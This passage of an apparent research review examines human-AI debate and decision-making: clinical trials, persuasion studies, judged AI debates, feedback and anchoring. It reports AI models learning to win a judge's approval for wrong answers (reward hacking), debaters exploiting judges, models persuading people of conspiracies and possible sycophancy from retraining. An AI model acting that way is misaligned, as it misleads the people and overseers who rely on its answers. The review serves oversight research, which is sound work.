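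This resistance would help less if the AI were more accurate. Debate reduced errors by 18 percentage points when the AI was wrong and increased them by 3 when it was right. If these effects were the same in other cases, debate would do better than explanation only when the AI was right less than 86% of the time, because 18 × 0.14 roughly equals 3 × 0.86. The effects would probably change, since people may find a better AI's arguments more convincing. Ma and colleagues also warn against applying their results to easier cases.

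The statistical model added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia. Of the 48 people who debated with the AI, 15 identified biases of this kind, which an accuracy figure would not show. One asked why an applicant's country should matter at all. Debaters made better decisions than the explanation group but trusted the AI less, rating it 4.5 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

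Explanation in the other direction worked less well. Ten debaters complained that the AI didn't consider human reasoning, and 13 were unsure why or how it had changed its view. One wondered whether the AI had changed its mind because of what he said or was just programmed to respond to his judgements, which was a reasonable suspicion given the formula.

### Doctors and a second opinion

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried a similar arrangement with 70 physicians and six cases based on real patients. One group first wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, using their usual reference works. They then gave the case and their answers to a customised version of GPT-4, which produced its own diagnoses, set out where it and the physicians agreed and disagreed, criticised both sides' answers, and invited discussion. The other group could use the AI from the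 start.

Specialists scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written them. The first group's average rose from 75% to 82% after the physicians consulted the AI. The second group averaged 85%, which was not significantly different. The AI alone averaged 87% on a sample of 30 answers, so there was no sign of complementary performance.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from argument. In the group that answered first, 14 of the 43 physicians never replied to the AI after giving it the case and their answers. All 14 still changed something in their answers, so reading the AI's comments was apparently enough. The AI also repeated many of these physicians' diagnoses, even when it was instructed to analyse the case first. The scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so consulting the AI sometimes made a good answer worse.

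An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and others used the same cases and scoring, and found no significant improvement when physicians had access to an ordinary language model. This suggests that the structured comparison of views helped, but the later physicians also had more experience with AI. Only 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Advice without debate can also help doctors. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the correct kidney diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with fixed suggestions from an AI and 37.2% without them. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. To show the value of debate, a trial therefore needs a group that receives the same AI's opinion but cannot reply to it. Ma and colleagues had such a group, but Everett and colleagues did not.

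A trial should also include some disagreements in which the human is right and some in which the AI is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes conversations in which a clinician challenges a model with their own reasoning over several turns. In some, the model has already chosen the correct diagnosis, and in others it has missed it. The aim is to find out whether the model catches the clinician's errors or goes along with them. As the title indicates, clinicians can steer a model toward either accurate or harmful recommendations.

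### Persuasion without a right answer

In 2019, before language models became widely available, IBM's Project Debater faced the champion debater Harish Natarajan in a public debate over whether governments should subsidise preschools. The audience voted before and after, and Natarajan won because more people moved to his side. This kind of contest measures persuasion, so the result doesn't show whether the audience's opinions became more accurate.

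Most later persuasion experiments have the same limitation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 short online debates in which 900 people argued with GPT-4 or with another person about social and political issues, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The experimenters chose each participant's side at random and asked participants before and after the debate how much they agreed with the proposition. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, education, politics and a few other personal details.

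When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64% of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person. The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* after they found a calculation error. The estimated difference is still large, at 49%, but chance could explain it (p = 0.07).

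Participants tended to end up agreeing more with the side they had defended, even though the experimenters had assigned it, in every condition except the one in which GPT-4 had personal details. This result is less prominent but matters more for the doctor. Defending a position may strengthen a person's belief in it, which could also help to explain why Ma and colleagues' debaters changed their minds so little.

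Persuasive arguments can also lead people away from the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Because of the random assignment and because participants began undecided, the comparison between the two directions was fair. The model could convince people that the theories were true. Afterwards, participants had a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims.

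*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a different standard for questions without a correct answer. It compares changes of opinion after conversations with language models to those in deliberative opinion polls, in which members of the public discuss a policy before giving their opinions. In 4,088 conversations about 65 policy questions, the six models affected people's opinions in very similar ways. The comparison can show whether an AI changes opinions as organised public discussion does, but it can't show that either change was an improvement.

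### Judging two AIs

In a judged debate, the person doesn't have to defend a position. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main results since Irving and colleagues proposed the method. In early tests, short debates about a text did not help human judges. Michael and others (2023) found that when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Khan and others (2024) found that making the debaters more persuasive helped judges in this situation. But when Kenton and others (2024) used weaker AI models as judges, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

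Some of the early success may therefore have come from the passages the debaters quoted, much as the judge in Irving's experiment with handwritten digits benefited from the pixels. These results are relevant when an agent has read a long patient record and the doctor hasn't, but less relevant when both have the facts and disagree about what they mean.

These experiments also provided little evidence about judges who already hold a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with different prior beliefs about COVID-19. Judges in each belief group were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the correlation between the final judgement and the truth was 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. Consultants who agreed with a judge often reinforced the judge's belief, whether or not it was correct, and judges often resisted consultants who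 disagreed with them.

Carro and colleagues took up the same question in five experiments with 507 people. They chose ten topics in science and technology that few people know well and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In one pair, the statement marked as true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it only funded research into them. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never existed is likely to believe the false statement. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with the wrong general belief about their topic.

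Each participant chose one of the two statements and rated their confidence. In the debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. A third group read a debate about one statement but then answered a question about a related one.

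| | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 people | 18 people |
| Debate, then a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 people | 11 people |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the pattern of changes is more impressive than the final accuracy. Of the people who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one, while only 11% of those who started with the right answer switched away from it. In consultancy, where people questioned a single advocate, the two rates were nearly the same, at 41% for those who started wrong and 44% for those who started right. Something in the debates helped people tell the two answers apart in a way that consultancy did not.

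A final accuracy of 57.6% is still low. Someone guessing by coin toss 92 times would be at least this accurate about 9% of the time. Participants who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, so most still chose the wrong statement after reading a debate in which one side argued for the right one.

The group with the related question did not improve significantly (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, because this group finished about as accurate as the first. But the uncertainty range for that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, and the questions before and after were different, so the data are compatible with both full carry-over and none.

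Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without improving accuracy. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68, and people who were more confident after debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the question in groups, 61% of all answers were right, as were 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75.

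The correct answers are less certain than they would be in a mathematics test, because no outside experts checked the statements. For example, one of the general statements marked as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed judge could reasonably dispute that, depending on what counts as an organ.

### Panels and votes

If one judge is right only slightly more often than not, several judges might do better. When three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

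p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.6 this is 65%, but for p = 0.4 it is 35%. A vote magnifies whichever tendency its members have.

Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% after. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after, which was the best result in the study. The researchers formed the groups after collecting the answers, and the members never met, so a hospital would want to see the result repeated with panels chosen in advance. After the debates, the unweighted majority was right in 83% of groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, but in only 42% of groups where most had started with the wrong one.

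In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy further; it was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. The participants apparently had little information to share beyond what the debate had given them. A panel of specialists who had each examined the patient might gain more from a discussion.

The debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Reading them raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. Many of these models had probably already learned the facts in training, so a debate could do little except make their answers less accurate.

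Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges and instructed some of them to start from a false belief. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. More than half of the minority judges gave in, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Even when no consensus was required, minority judges who started from the correct belief gave up a right answer more often than those who started from the false belief gave up a wrong one. In panels of different models the reverse was true, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement.

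### Knowing the AI's answer in advance

Unlike a debate judge, who hears two answers on equal terms, the doctor usually knows which answer the agent favours and that the agent is usually right. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on this situation, in which people knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. GPT-3.5's own answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of each participant's four questions. Half of the participants began by reading AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

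Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the AI's answers would have given them 75%. When the AI's answer was wrong, they got the question right in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). In 40 of those 72 cases, they had caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the AI had changed its answer and argued for the right one during the conversation, so the participant didn't have to resist it.

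Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it made people less inclined to follow the AI. Someone who started at 50% would typically have moved to about 74% in favour of the AI's answer after reading both arguments, and to about 83% without them. People who had read both were also more accurate in the cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that showing people both arguments could be a simple precaution. However, these participants' probabilities were less accurate overall, as measured by the Brier score. They had less confidence in the AI, which was right three times out of four.

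People had much more time in the second experiment. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it, about the same as the AI's own 75%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a layperson's research in a useful direction.

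After doing research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and this included those who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants may have taken support for any part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion. In one Lojban question, the two possible translations differed by a single word. Someone who looked up the rest of the sentence would find that the AI had translated it correctly, and might trust its answer more without checking the disputed word.

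Another possible explanation, besides bias, is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong are also ones on which a web search misleads people who have never seen the AI's answer. In a rough comparison, ten people who worked without any AI were right 73% of the time on average, so seeing the AI's answer brought no clear benefit or harm. But their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the two best scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. This suggests that seeing the AI's answer moved both strong and weak researchers towards the AI's own accuracy, but a comparison group of ten is too small to establish that.

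### Training the debaters

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed an existing model to debate, whereas Irving and colleagues had proposed training debaters to win. Training could make honest debaters better at exposing errors, or teach dishonest ones to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate on mathematics problems whose answers the researchers could check. A version of Google's Gemini model proposed solutions, a critic argued against them, and a weaker Gemini model judged. When the researchers trained a model to satisfy the same judge without a critic, it quickly learned to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic, the judge remained reliable throughout training, and the trained model reached higher accuracy and kept it.

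The result supports Irving's idea that rivalry can protect a weak judge, but the players need constraints, because without them the critic may learn to fool the judge instead. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Wells and others, in which training also improved mathematical accuracy while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. The judge in the Gemini experiment was an AI that did not change during training. A person can learn from being fooled, but also has weaknesses that an AI judge may not share.

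### From judge to party

The table compares the main experiments with Li's five requirements.

| Experiment | Person's role | Unified goal | Reasons from own view | Explanation both ways | Clear criterion | Learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Party | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not built in |
| Everett and colleagues | Party | Yes | AI often copied | Optional | Yes | Not built in |
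| Salvi and colleagues | Party | No | No, assigned sides | Yes | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Judge | Not between debaters | No, assigned sides | No, judge could not reply | Yes | No |
| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | Questioner | Yes | Little on the person's side | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | None | Not between debaters | Partly | Between AIs only | Yes | Yes, by the debaters |

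*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* matches Carro's debate condition on the five requirements, and the conspiracy experiments resemble those of Salvi and colleagues. No experiment met all five, and none removed just one requirement to test whether it was necessary.

The results for judges don't transfer directly to the doctor, who has no second agent to expose what the first leaves out. In that respect the doctor's position is closer to consultancy, which did not improve accuracy in Carro's experiment. But the consultant there argued for whichever answer the experimenters assigned. In open consultancy, the agent argues for the answer it considers most likely, so it will be right more often, and so will a doctor who follows it. This makes open consultancy hard to beat. According to *Confirmation bias*, no published test known in 2025 had shown any method of this kind beating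 it with human judges and a leading model.

The doctor also has a position to defend. Carro's judges recorded an answer privately and could abandon it without embarrassment. A doctor who has just given an agent three reasons for waiting may find it harder to change their mind, as the hardening of opinion in Salvi's debates suggests. This effect might be weaker with an AI than with a colleague. Salvi's participants agreed more with opponents they believed to be AIs, although being persuaded may have led them to guess that the opponent was an AI.

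On the other hand, the doctor has information to contribute, such as that the abdomen is soft. Carro chose topics that participants knew little about, and those in the debate condition couldn't tell the debaters anything. Judged debate therefore can't show the benefit of such information. Its results may underestimate the benefit of human-AI debate when the person has information that the AI lacks, and overestimate it when the person has only an opinion.

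In one of Carro's experiments, 105 participants judged a debate and then discussed the question with two language models, each of which argued for one of the statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, with nine people changing to the right answer and six to the wrong one. This is not clear evidence that taking part improves accuracy beyond watching a debate. However, the discussion was short, the models had written their opening arguments in advance, and the participants again had little knowledge of their own.

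The doctor can still use the most useful feature of a judged debate by asking the agent for the best case for treating and the best case for waiting before either of them commits to an answer. To test whether it is then better to argue with the agent or to watch two agents argue, a hospital could randomly assign doctors to one or the other on the same cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 67% accuracy, it would need about 740 independent decisions in each group, eight times as many as in Carro's debate condition.

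## Learning after the debate

Li's fifth requirement is that both sides adjust their knowledge after a debate, but hardly any of these experiments included this step. Suppose the doctor and the agent disagreed about the patient who had climbed three flights of stairs, and she turned out to have no infection. Both can learn the answer to this case, which will matter if she comes back next week. They can learn to reason better about such cases, for instance that a fast pulse means little until the patient has rested. They can also learn how far to trust each other on such cases.

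A doctor can learn one of these without the others. A doctor who is told only that this patient was healthy learns nothing about the next patient. One who learns to trust the agent on fast pulses will make better decisions with the agent, but will be no better at reading a pulse when the agent is unavailable.

### Learning whom to trust on what

Learned trust is a bias discount that each side works out from experience. Suppose the doctor and the agent have disagreed about suspected infections 20 times, and the agent proved right in 14. If the doctor began with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the chance that the agent will be right in the next such disagreement is

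(14 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 15/22 ≈ 68%.

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps a short record from producing extreme estimates. After a single disagreement that the agent won, the formula gives 2/3 instead of 100%. The agent can use the same record to estimate the doctor's chance at 7/22, or 32%.

The debate can still change these figures. Based on the record, the odds start at 15 to 7 in the agent's favour. If the doctor reports a finding that, among disagreements, is three times as common when the doctor is right as when the agent is right, the odds become 15 to 21, and the agent's chance of being right falls to 42%.

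With only twenty cases, the agent's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 48% to 85%, and it may differ between groups of patients. Suppose the agent was right in 11 of 12 disagreements about younger patients but only 3 of 8 about elderly ones. The formula gives 86% for the young and 40% for the elderly, so the doctor should lean towards the agent's view for younger patients and towards their own for elderly ones. But with only eight elderly patients, there is still a 25% chance that the agent is right more often than the doctor in such disagreements. If the same proportion held over 80 elderly patients, that chance would be about 1%. Narrower categories make the record more relevant to the next patient, but it takes longer to collect enough cases in each.

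The record also has to show who was right, which the debate can't establish. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, suppose the doctor took every change of mind as proof that the agent was right. The doctor would credit the agent with 26 successes, even though 8 of them were harmful persuasions, and would count the 12 cases in which the agent was right but unconvincing as failures.

Unreliable outcomes also make the record less accurate. If the outcome points to the wrong side in one case out of five, an agent that is right in 80% of disagreements will appear to be right in only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). More cases won't correct this, because each has the same chance of a misleading outcome.

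Few experiments have given people the feedback they would need to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro's first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only 10 gave participants feedback on the right answers in any condition.

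Feedback seems to matter most when the AI explains itself. When people received explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people received both, the combination tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). This may be why explanations made no difference on average in the original analysis, since people who never learn the outcome can't tell which explanations to believe. However, only 24 results came from conditions with both, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

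A hospital could also tell doctors where the agent fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), such descriptions improved people's performance when they classified reviews and birds, but not satellite images. Doctors would learn from one audit of many doctors' cases what would otherwise take each of them years of experience. The hospital would need to repeat the audit for every new version of the agent, because a record of 14 out of 20 applies only to the version tested.

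### What people learn from AI

People and AI can learn from each other, but this doesn't happen automatically. In *Do We Learn From Each Other*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran three two-stage online experiments in which people and an AI of similar, moderate ability classified emotions. They looked for learning that would help each side when it later worked alone, and report the first empirical evidence of effective learning by both. But the AI's feedback and the way the two divided the work had unequal and potentially harmful effects, which depended on people's capacity for cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of checking an answer that seems obvious.

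The evidence from games covers much longer periods. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program stronger than any person to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and strong programs became available.

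The professionals seem to have learned something general about how to choose a move, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they looked only at the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where players could hardly have memorised their replies, because 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the data by move 21.

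The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, which timing alone doesn't prove. Korean Go players who were serving in the army without access to the new software did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four leading grandmasters specific ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that guided its plans, and kept those that another program could learn and that human games seemed to lack. The grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles on the same patterns. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying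 the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards.

All four grandmasters improved, solving between one and five more puzzles. But the study had no comparison group, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

### Skills that fade and unequal gains

Endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, may have lost skill after working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help detect growths. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into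 cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

A fall of six percentage points would be serious for patients, but the software may not have caused it. The study didn't assign examinations at random, so the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

People may also choose the feedback they learn least from. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed 52,000 players on an online chess site where they can ask a program to grade their moves after a game and show them better ones. Players asked for this analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. Those who had it analyse their losses later played better, while those who had it analyse their wins later played slightly worse.

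Motivation seems to explain these differences. Once Riedl and Bogert corrected for which players chose to ask for feedback, its average effect was zero. Before that correction, stronger players gained more from each analysis than weaker ones, so free access for everyone was associated with a wider gap in skill. The correction is open to question because it relies partly on when a player first discovered the feature, and keen players probably discover it sooner. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a debating agent by the doctors who choose to use it most. It also suggests that hospitals should choose which debates doctors review afterwards, since doctors may prefer to review the ones they won.

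### Whether arguing teaches more

None of these studies tested argument. The Go professionals and grandmasters studied an AI's moves, the endoscopists worked with detection software, and the online players read an analysis of their games. Lu's experiments varied the AI's feedback and the workflow.

*The Function Of Argumentation Dialogue In Cooperative Problem-Solving* (1998), a study of physics pupils, gives three reasons to think argument would teach more. First, people who defend a proposal have to state reasons they had left unspoken, and in earlier experiments, students who explained their solutions aloud became better at solving problems. Second, losing an argument may lead someone to drop a false belief, although people can concede a point without believing it. Third, people often have to make a claim's meaning more precise to attack or defend it.

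The benefit of explaining might not depend on the listener. A doctor who tells the agent why a patient can wait may notice a gap in the argument before the agent replies. The doctor would gain less if the agent wrote both sides and the doctor only chose between them.

In *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents*, Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 144 undergraduates prepare for debates by working with language-model agents built to disagree with them. Each student worked with two agents. One had only a conflicting position and a common goal, while the system continually steered the other to follow rules for skilled disagreement, such as changing its position when it met compelling evidence.

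Students who wanted control liked that the looser agent would stop objecting when asked. Those who wanted an intellectual challenge preferred the agent with rules, which they found better for creativity. Students rated the agents' abilities lower when the researchers told them how the agents were designed to behave. A hospital should tell its doctors when an agent has instructions to disagree, but doing so may lower their opinion of the agent's abilities.

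The study measured engagement, the students' sense of control and the quality of their arguments. It did not test whether students argued better alone afterwards, so it shows how people respond to a disagreeing agent but not what they learn from it. Carro's test with related questions was too imprecise to show whether the benefit of a debate extends to those questions.

Debate could even weaken the skill it exercises. De Jong warns that professionals who are prompted to reflect may come to do so only when a system prompts them, or may learn to answer a familiar prompt without thinking. A doctor could similarly stop looking for objections because the agent always supplies them. A hospital can check for this by tracking the accuracy of the answers doctors write down before each debate. It would need about 1,000 answers from each period it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from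 66% to 60%. It should also include some cases with no debate afterward, since doctors may put less effort into a first answer when they know the agent will challenge it.

### What can change in the agent

The idea of a machine that learns from its human partner is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Pierre Dillenbourg and John Self built an artificial co-learner, a program meant to learn by interacting with its human partner. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists later systems where both the person and the machine learn, including one where a person and a robot learn a symbolic language for the robot's needs.

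Most current agents don't learn from a conversation as a person would. Their weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, usually stay fixed during use. The agent's behaviour can still change in several ways.

| What changes | Who usually controls it | How far a mistake spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the text of the current conversation | The doctor | The rest of the conversation |
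| Stored memory: notes that the system adds to later conversations | The doctor or the hospital, within the developer's settings | Later patients, until someone deletes the note |
| Calibration layer: a separate program that adjusts the answers in light of past results | The hospital or the developer | All cases of that kind |
| Weights | The developer, or a hospital that trains its own copy | Everyone who uses that version |

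If the doctor says that the patient has just climbed the stairs, that fact belongs in the context. A stored note that patients on this ward climb stairs to reach the nurse could help with the next patient. The note should include the source of the claim so that someone can check it if the ward moves.

A calibration layer can learn how far to trust each side without changing either. Collina and colleagues' procedure for conversation calibration works this way. *L2CU* (2026) describes a layer that learns the pattern of errors a particular user and model make together, and can sometimes find the right answer when both are wrong. Suppose that when a particular doctor diagnoses a kidney infection and the model diagnoses a chest infection, the patient usually turns out to have appendicitis. The layer can then suggest appendicitis, although neither side did. This lets it exceed the ceiling set by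 the error overlap, but only after the doctor and model have given that pair of answers for enough patients whose outcomes are known.

All these forms of learning can go wrong if the agent learns from a debate that the doctor won despite being wrong. In the 100 decisions, the doctor held firm in 19 disagreements and was wrong in 12 of them. An agent that treated each of the 19 as a correction would learn the wrong answer 63% of the time. An error that stays in the context can still harm the current patient, but one saved to memory can become a false rule, such as "fever is no reason to treat elderly patients", that the agent applies to hundreds of other patients.

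Errors in the weights are the hardest to find and reverse. Training on these conversations could also make the model more sycophantic. The agent would then agree with the doctor from the start on the next similar patient, and no debate would reveal the error.

The hospital can avoid much of this by storing both positions as unresolved until it knows the outcome. If the hospital never learns the outcome, the agent can keep the doctor's facts but shouldn't treat the doctor's conclusion as correct. Before deploying a retrained model, the developer can test it on old disagreements, including some that the doctor won but should have lost.

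Even correct learning by one side can lead to errors, because the other side's record of its mistakes is then out of date. If retraining corrects the agent's mistakes with elderly patients, a doctor who has learned to discount its advice about them will now discount good advice. The developer should therefore tell doctors which kinds of case a new version handles differently.

### Whether a good decision needs it

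What the two sides learn after a debate comes too late for that decision, but it can improve later ones. In the 100 decisions, the doctor and the agent disagreed 45 times. A doctor who knew from past outcomes that the agent was usually right could have sided with it in all 45 disagreements and been right in 30 of them instead of 25.

A record by type of case could do better still. Suppose the agent was right in 23 of 25 disagreements about younger patients and 7 of 20 about elderly ones. A doctor who had learned this pattern could follow the agent on younger patients and overrule it on elderly ones, and would be right in 23 + 13 = 36 disagreements. Adding the 45 cases in which both were right from the start gives 81% accuracy, compared with 75% for the agent alone. The pair would achieve complementary performance without either side arguing better.

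Learning may therefore be the most valuable item on Li's list for a doctor and an agent who work together every day, provided they see the outcomes soon enough. It matters much less for a decision they will face only once, such as where to build a new hospital. They would have no record of similar disagreements and little chance to use what they learned, so they would have to rely on reasons that each can check.

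## Where the requirements conflict

Meeting one of Li's requirements can make another harder to meet. The doctor and the agent have to explain their views to each other, but hearing the other's view makes each less independent. If they learn from each other, they may have fewer mistakes to correct in later debates. The criterion they fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong. As one side becomes more expert, the other has less to add.

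### Who answers first

People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathologists who received advice from an AI. On average, their final estimates lay about halfway between their own earlier estimates and the AI's. Moving halfway can be sensible when the two estimates are equally good. But the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, even though such pressure doesn't make the AI more accurate.

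One remedy is for the doctor to write down an answer before seeing the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was right on 75% of the questions, recommended a replacement and explained it. Some participants saw the recommendation at once, while others had to answer first, wait for it or ask for it.

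When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, these obstacles reduced the share of people who picked the same one from 64% to 48% and raised the share who picked the right one from 8% to 27%. People with no AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles only partly offset the harm from the AI's wrong answers. Accuracy over all the questions was almost the same with the obstacles (57%) as without them (56%), so the obstacles must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. The three designs gave similar results, so answering first may be no better than a short wait.

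Specialists show a similar pattern. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. Those who answered first changed their minds in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these small differences could be due to chance. For findings that needed immediate care, the order had almost no effect on how often radiologists accepted what the AI had flagged.

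Answering first therefore protects the doctor from a poor AI but makes it harder to benefit from a good one. If the effects in Buçinca's experiment held elsewhere, the gain of 19 points and the loss of 5 would balance when the AI was right 79% of the time. If the AI was right more often than that, the doctor would do better to see its answer at once. A trial described earlier, in which the AI outscored the physicians, is consistent with this. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports that physicians who could use the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, though the difference in total scores was not significant.

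Even when the AI improves, the hospital still needs doctors' first answers to measure whether debates help. It could ask for them in a random sample of cases instead of every case.

An agent can anchor too, but this is easier to prevent. In the same trial, the AI's list of next steps included all of the physician's steps in 52% of sampled cases when it had read the physician's answers, and in 24% when it had not. A hospital can have the agent analyse the record in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the physician's view, then reveal both answers together.

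The remaining problem is the doctor's attachment to their own answer, which a suitable explanation might reduce. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people estimated sale prices alone and then with an AI. When the AI gave no explanation, they stayed closer to their own first estimates. A standard explanation, which listed how much each feature contributed, tended to pull them towards the AI's estimate. An explanation designed to highlight what the AI could add to human judgement did not increase either tendency. An agent applying this to the doctor's case would start with what the doctor has probably not considered, rather than with everything the agent used.

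### Learning and staying different

After a year of debates, the doctor may have become more accurate by learning from the agent. Whether the two also do better together depends on what the doctor learned. In the invented figures below, the doctor and the agent each start by getting 80 of 100 cases right, and their errors are independent. The doctor then improves to 86 in one of two ways, while the agent stays the same. Debate settles three-quarters of their disagreements correctly.

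| Cases out of 100 | At the start | Doctor imitates the agent | Doctor learns from outcomes |
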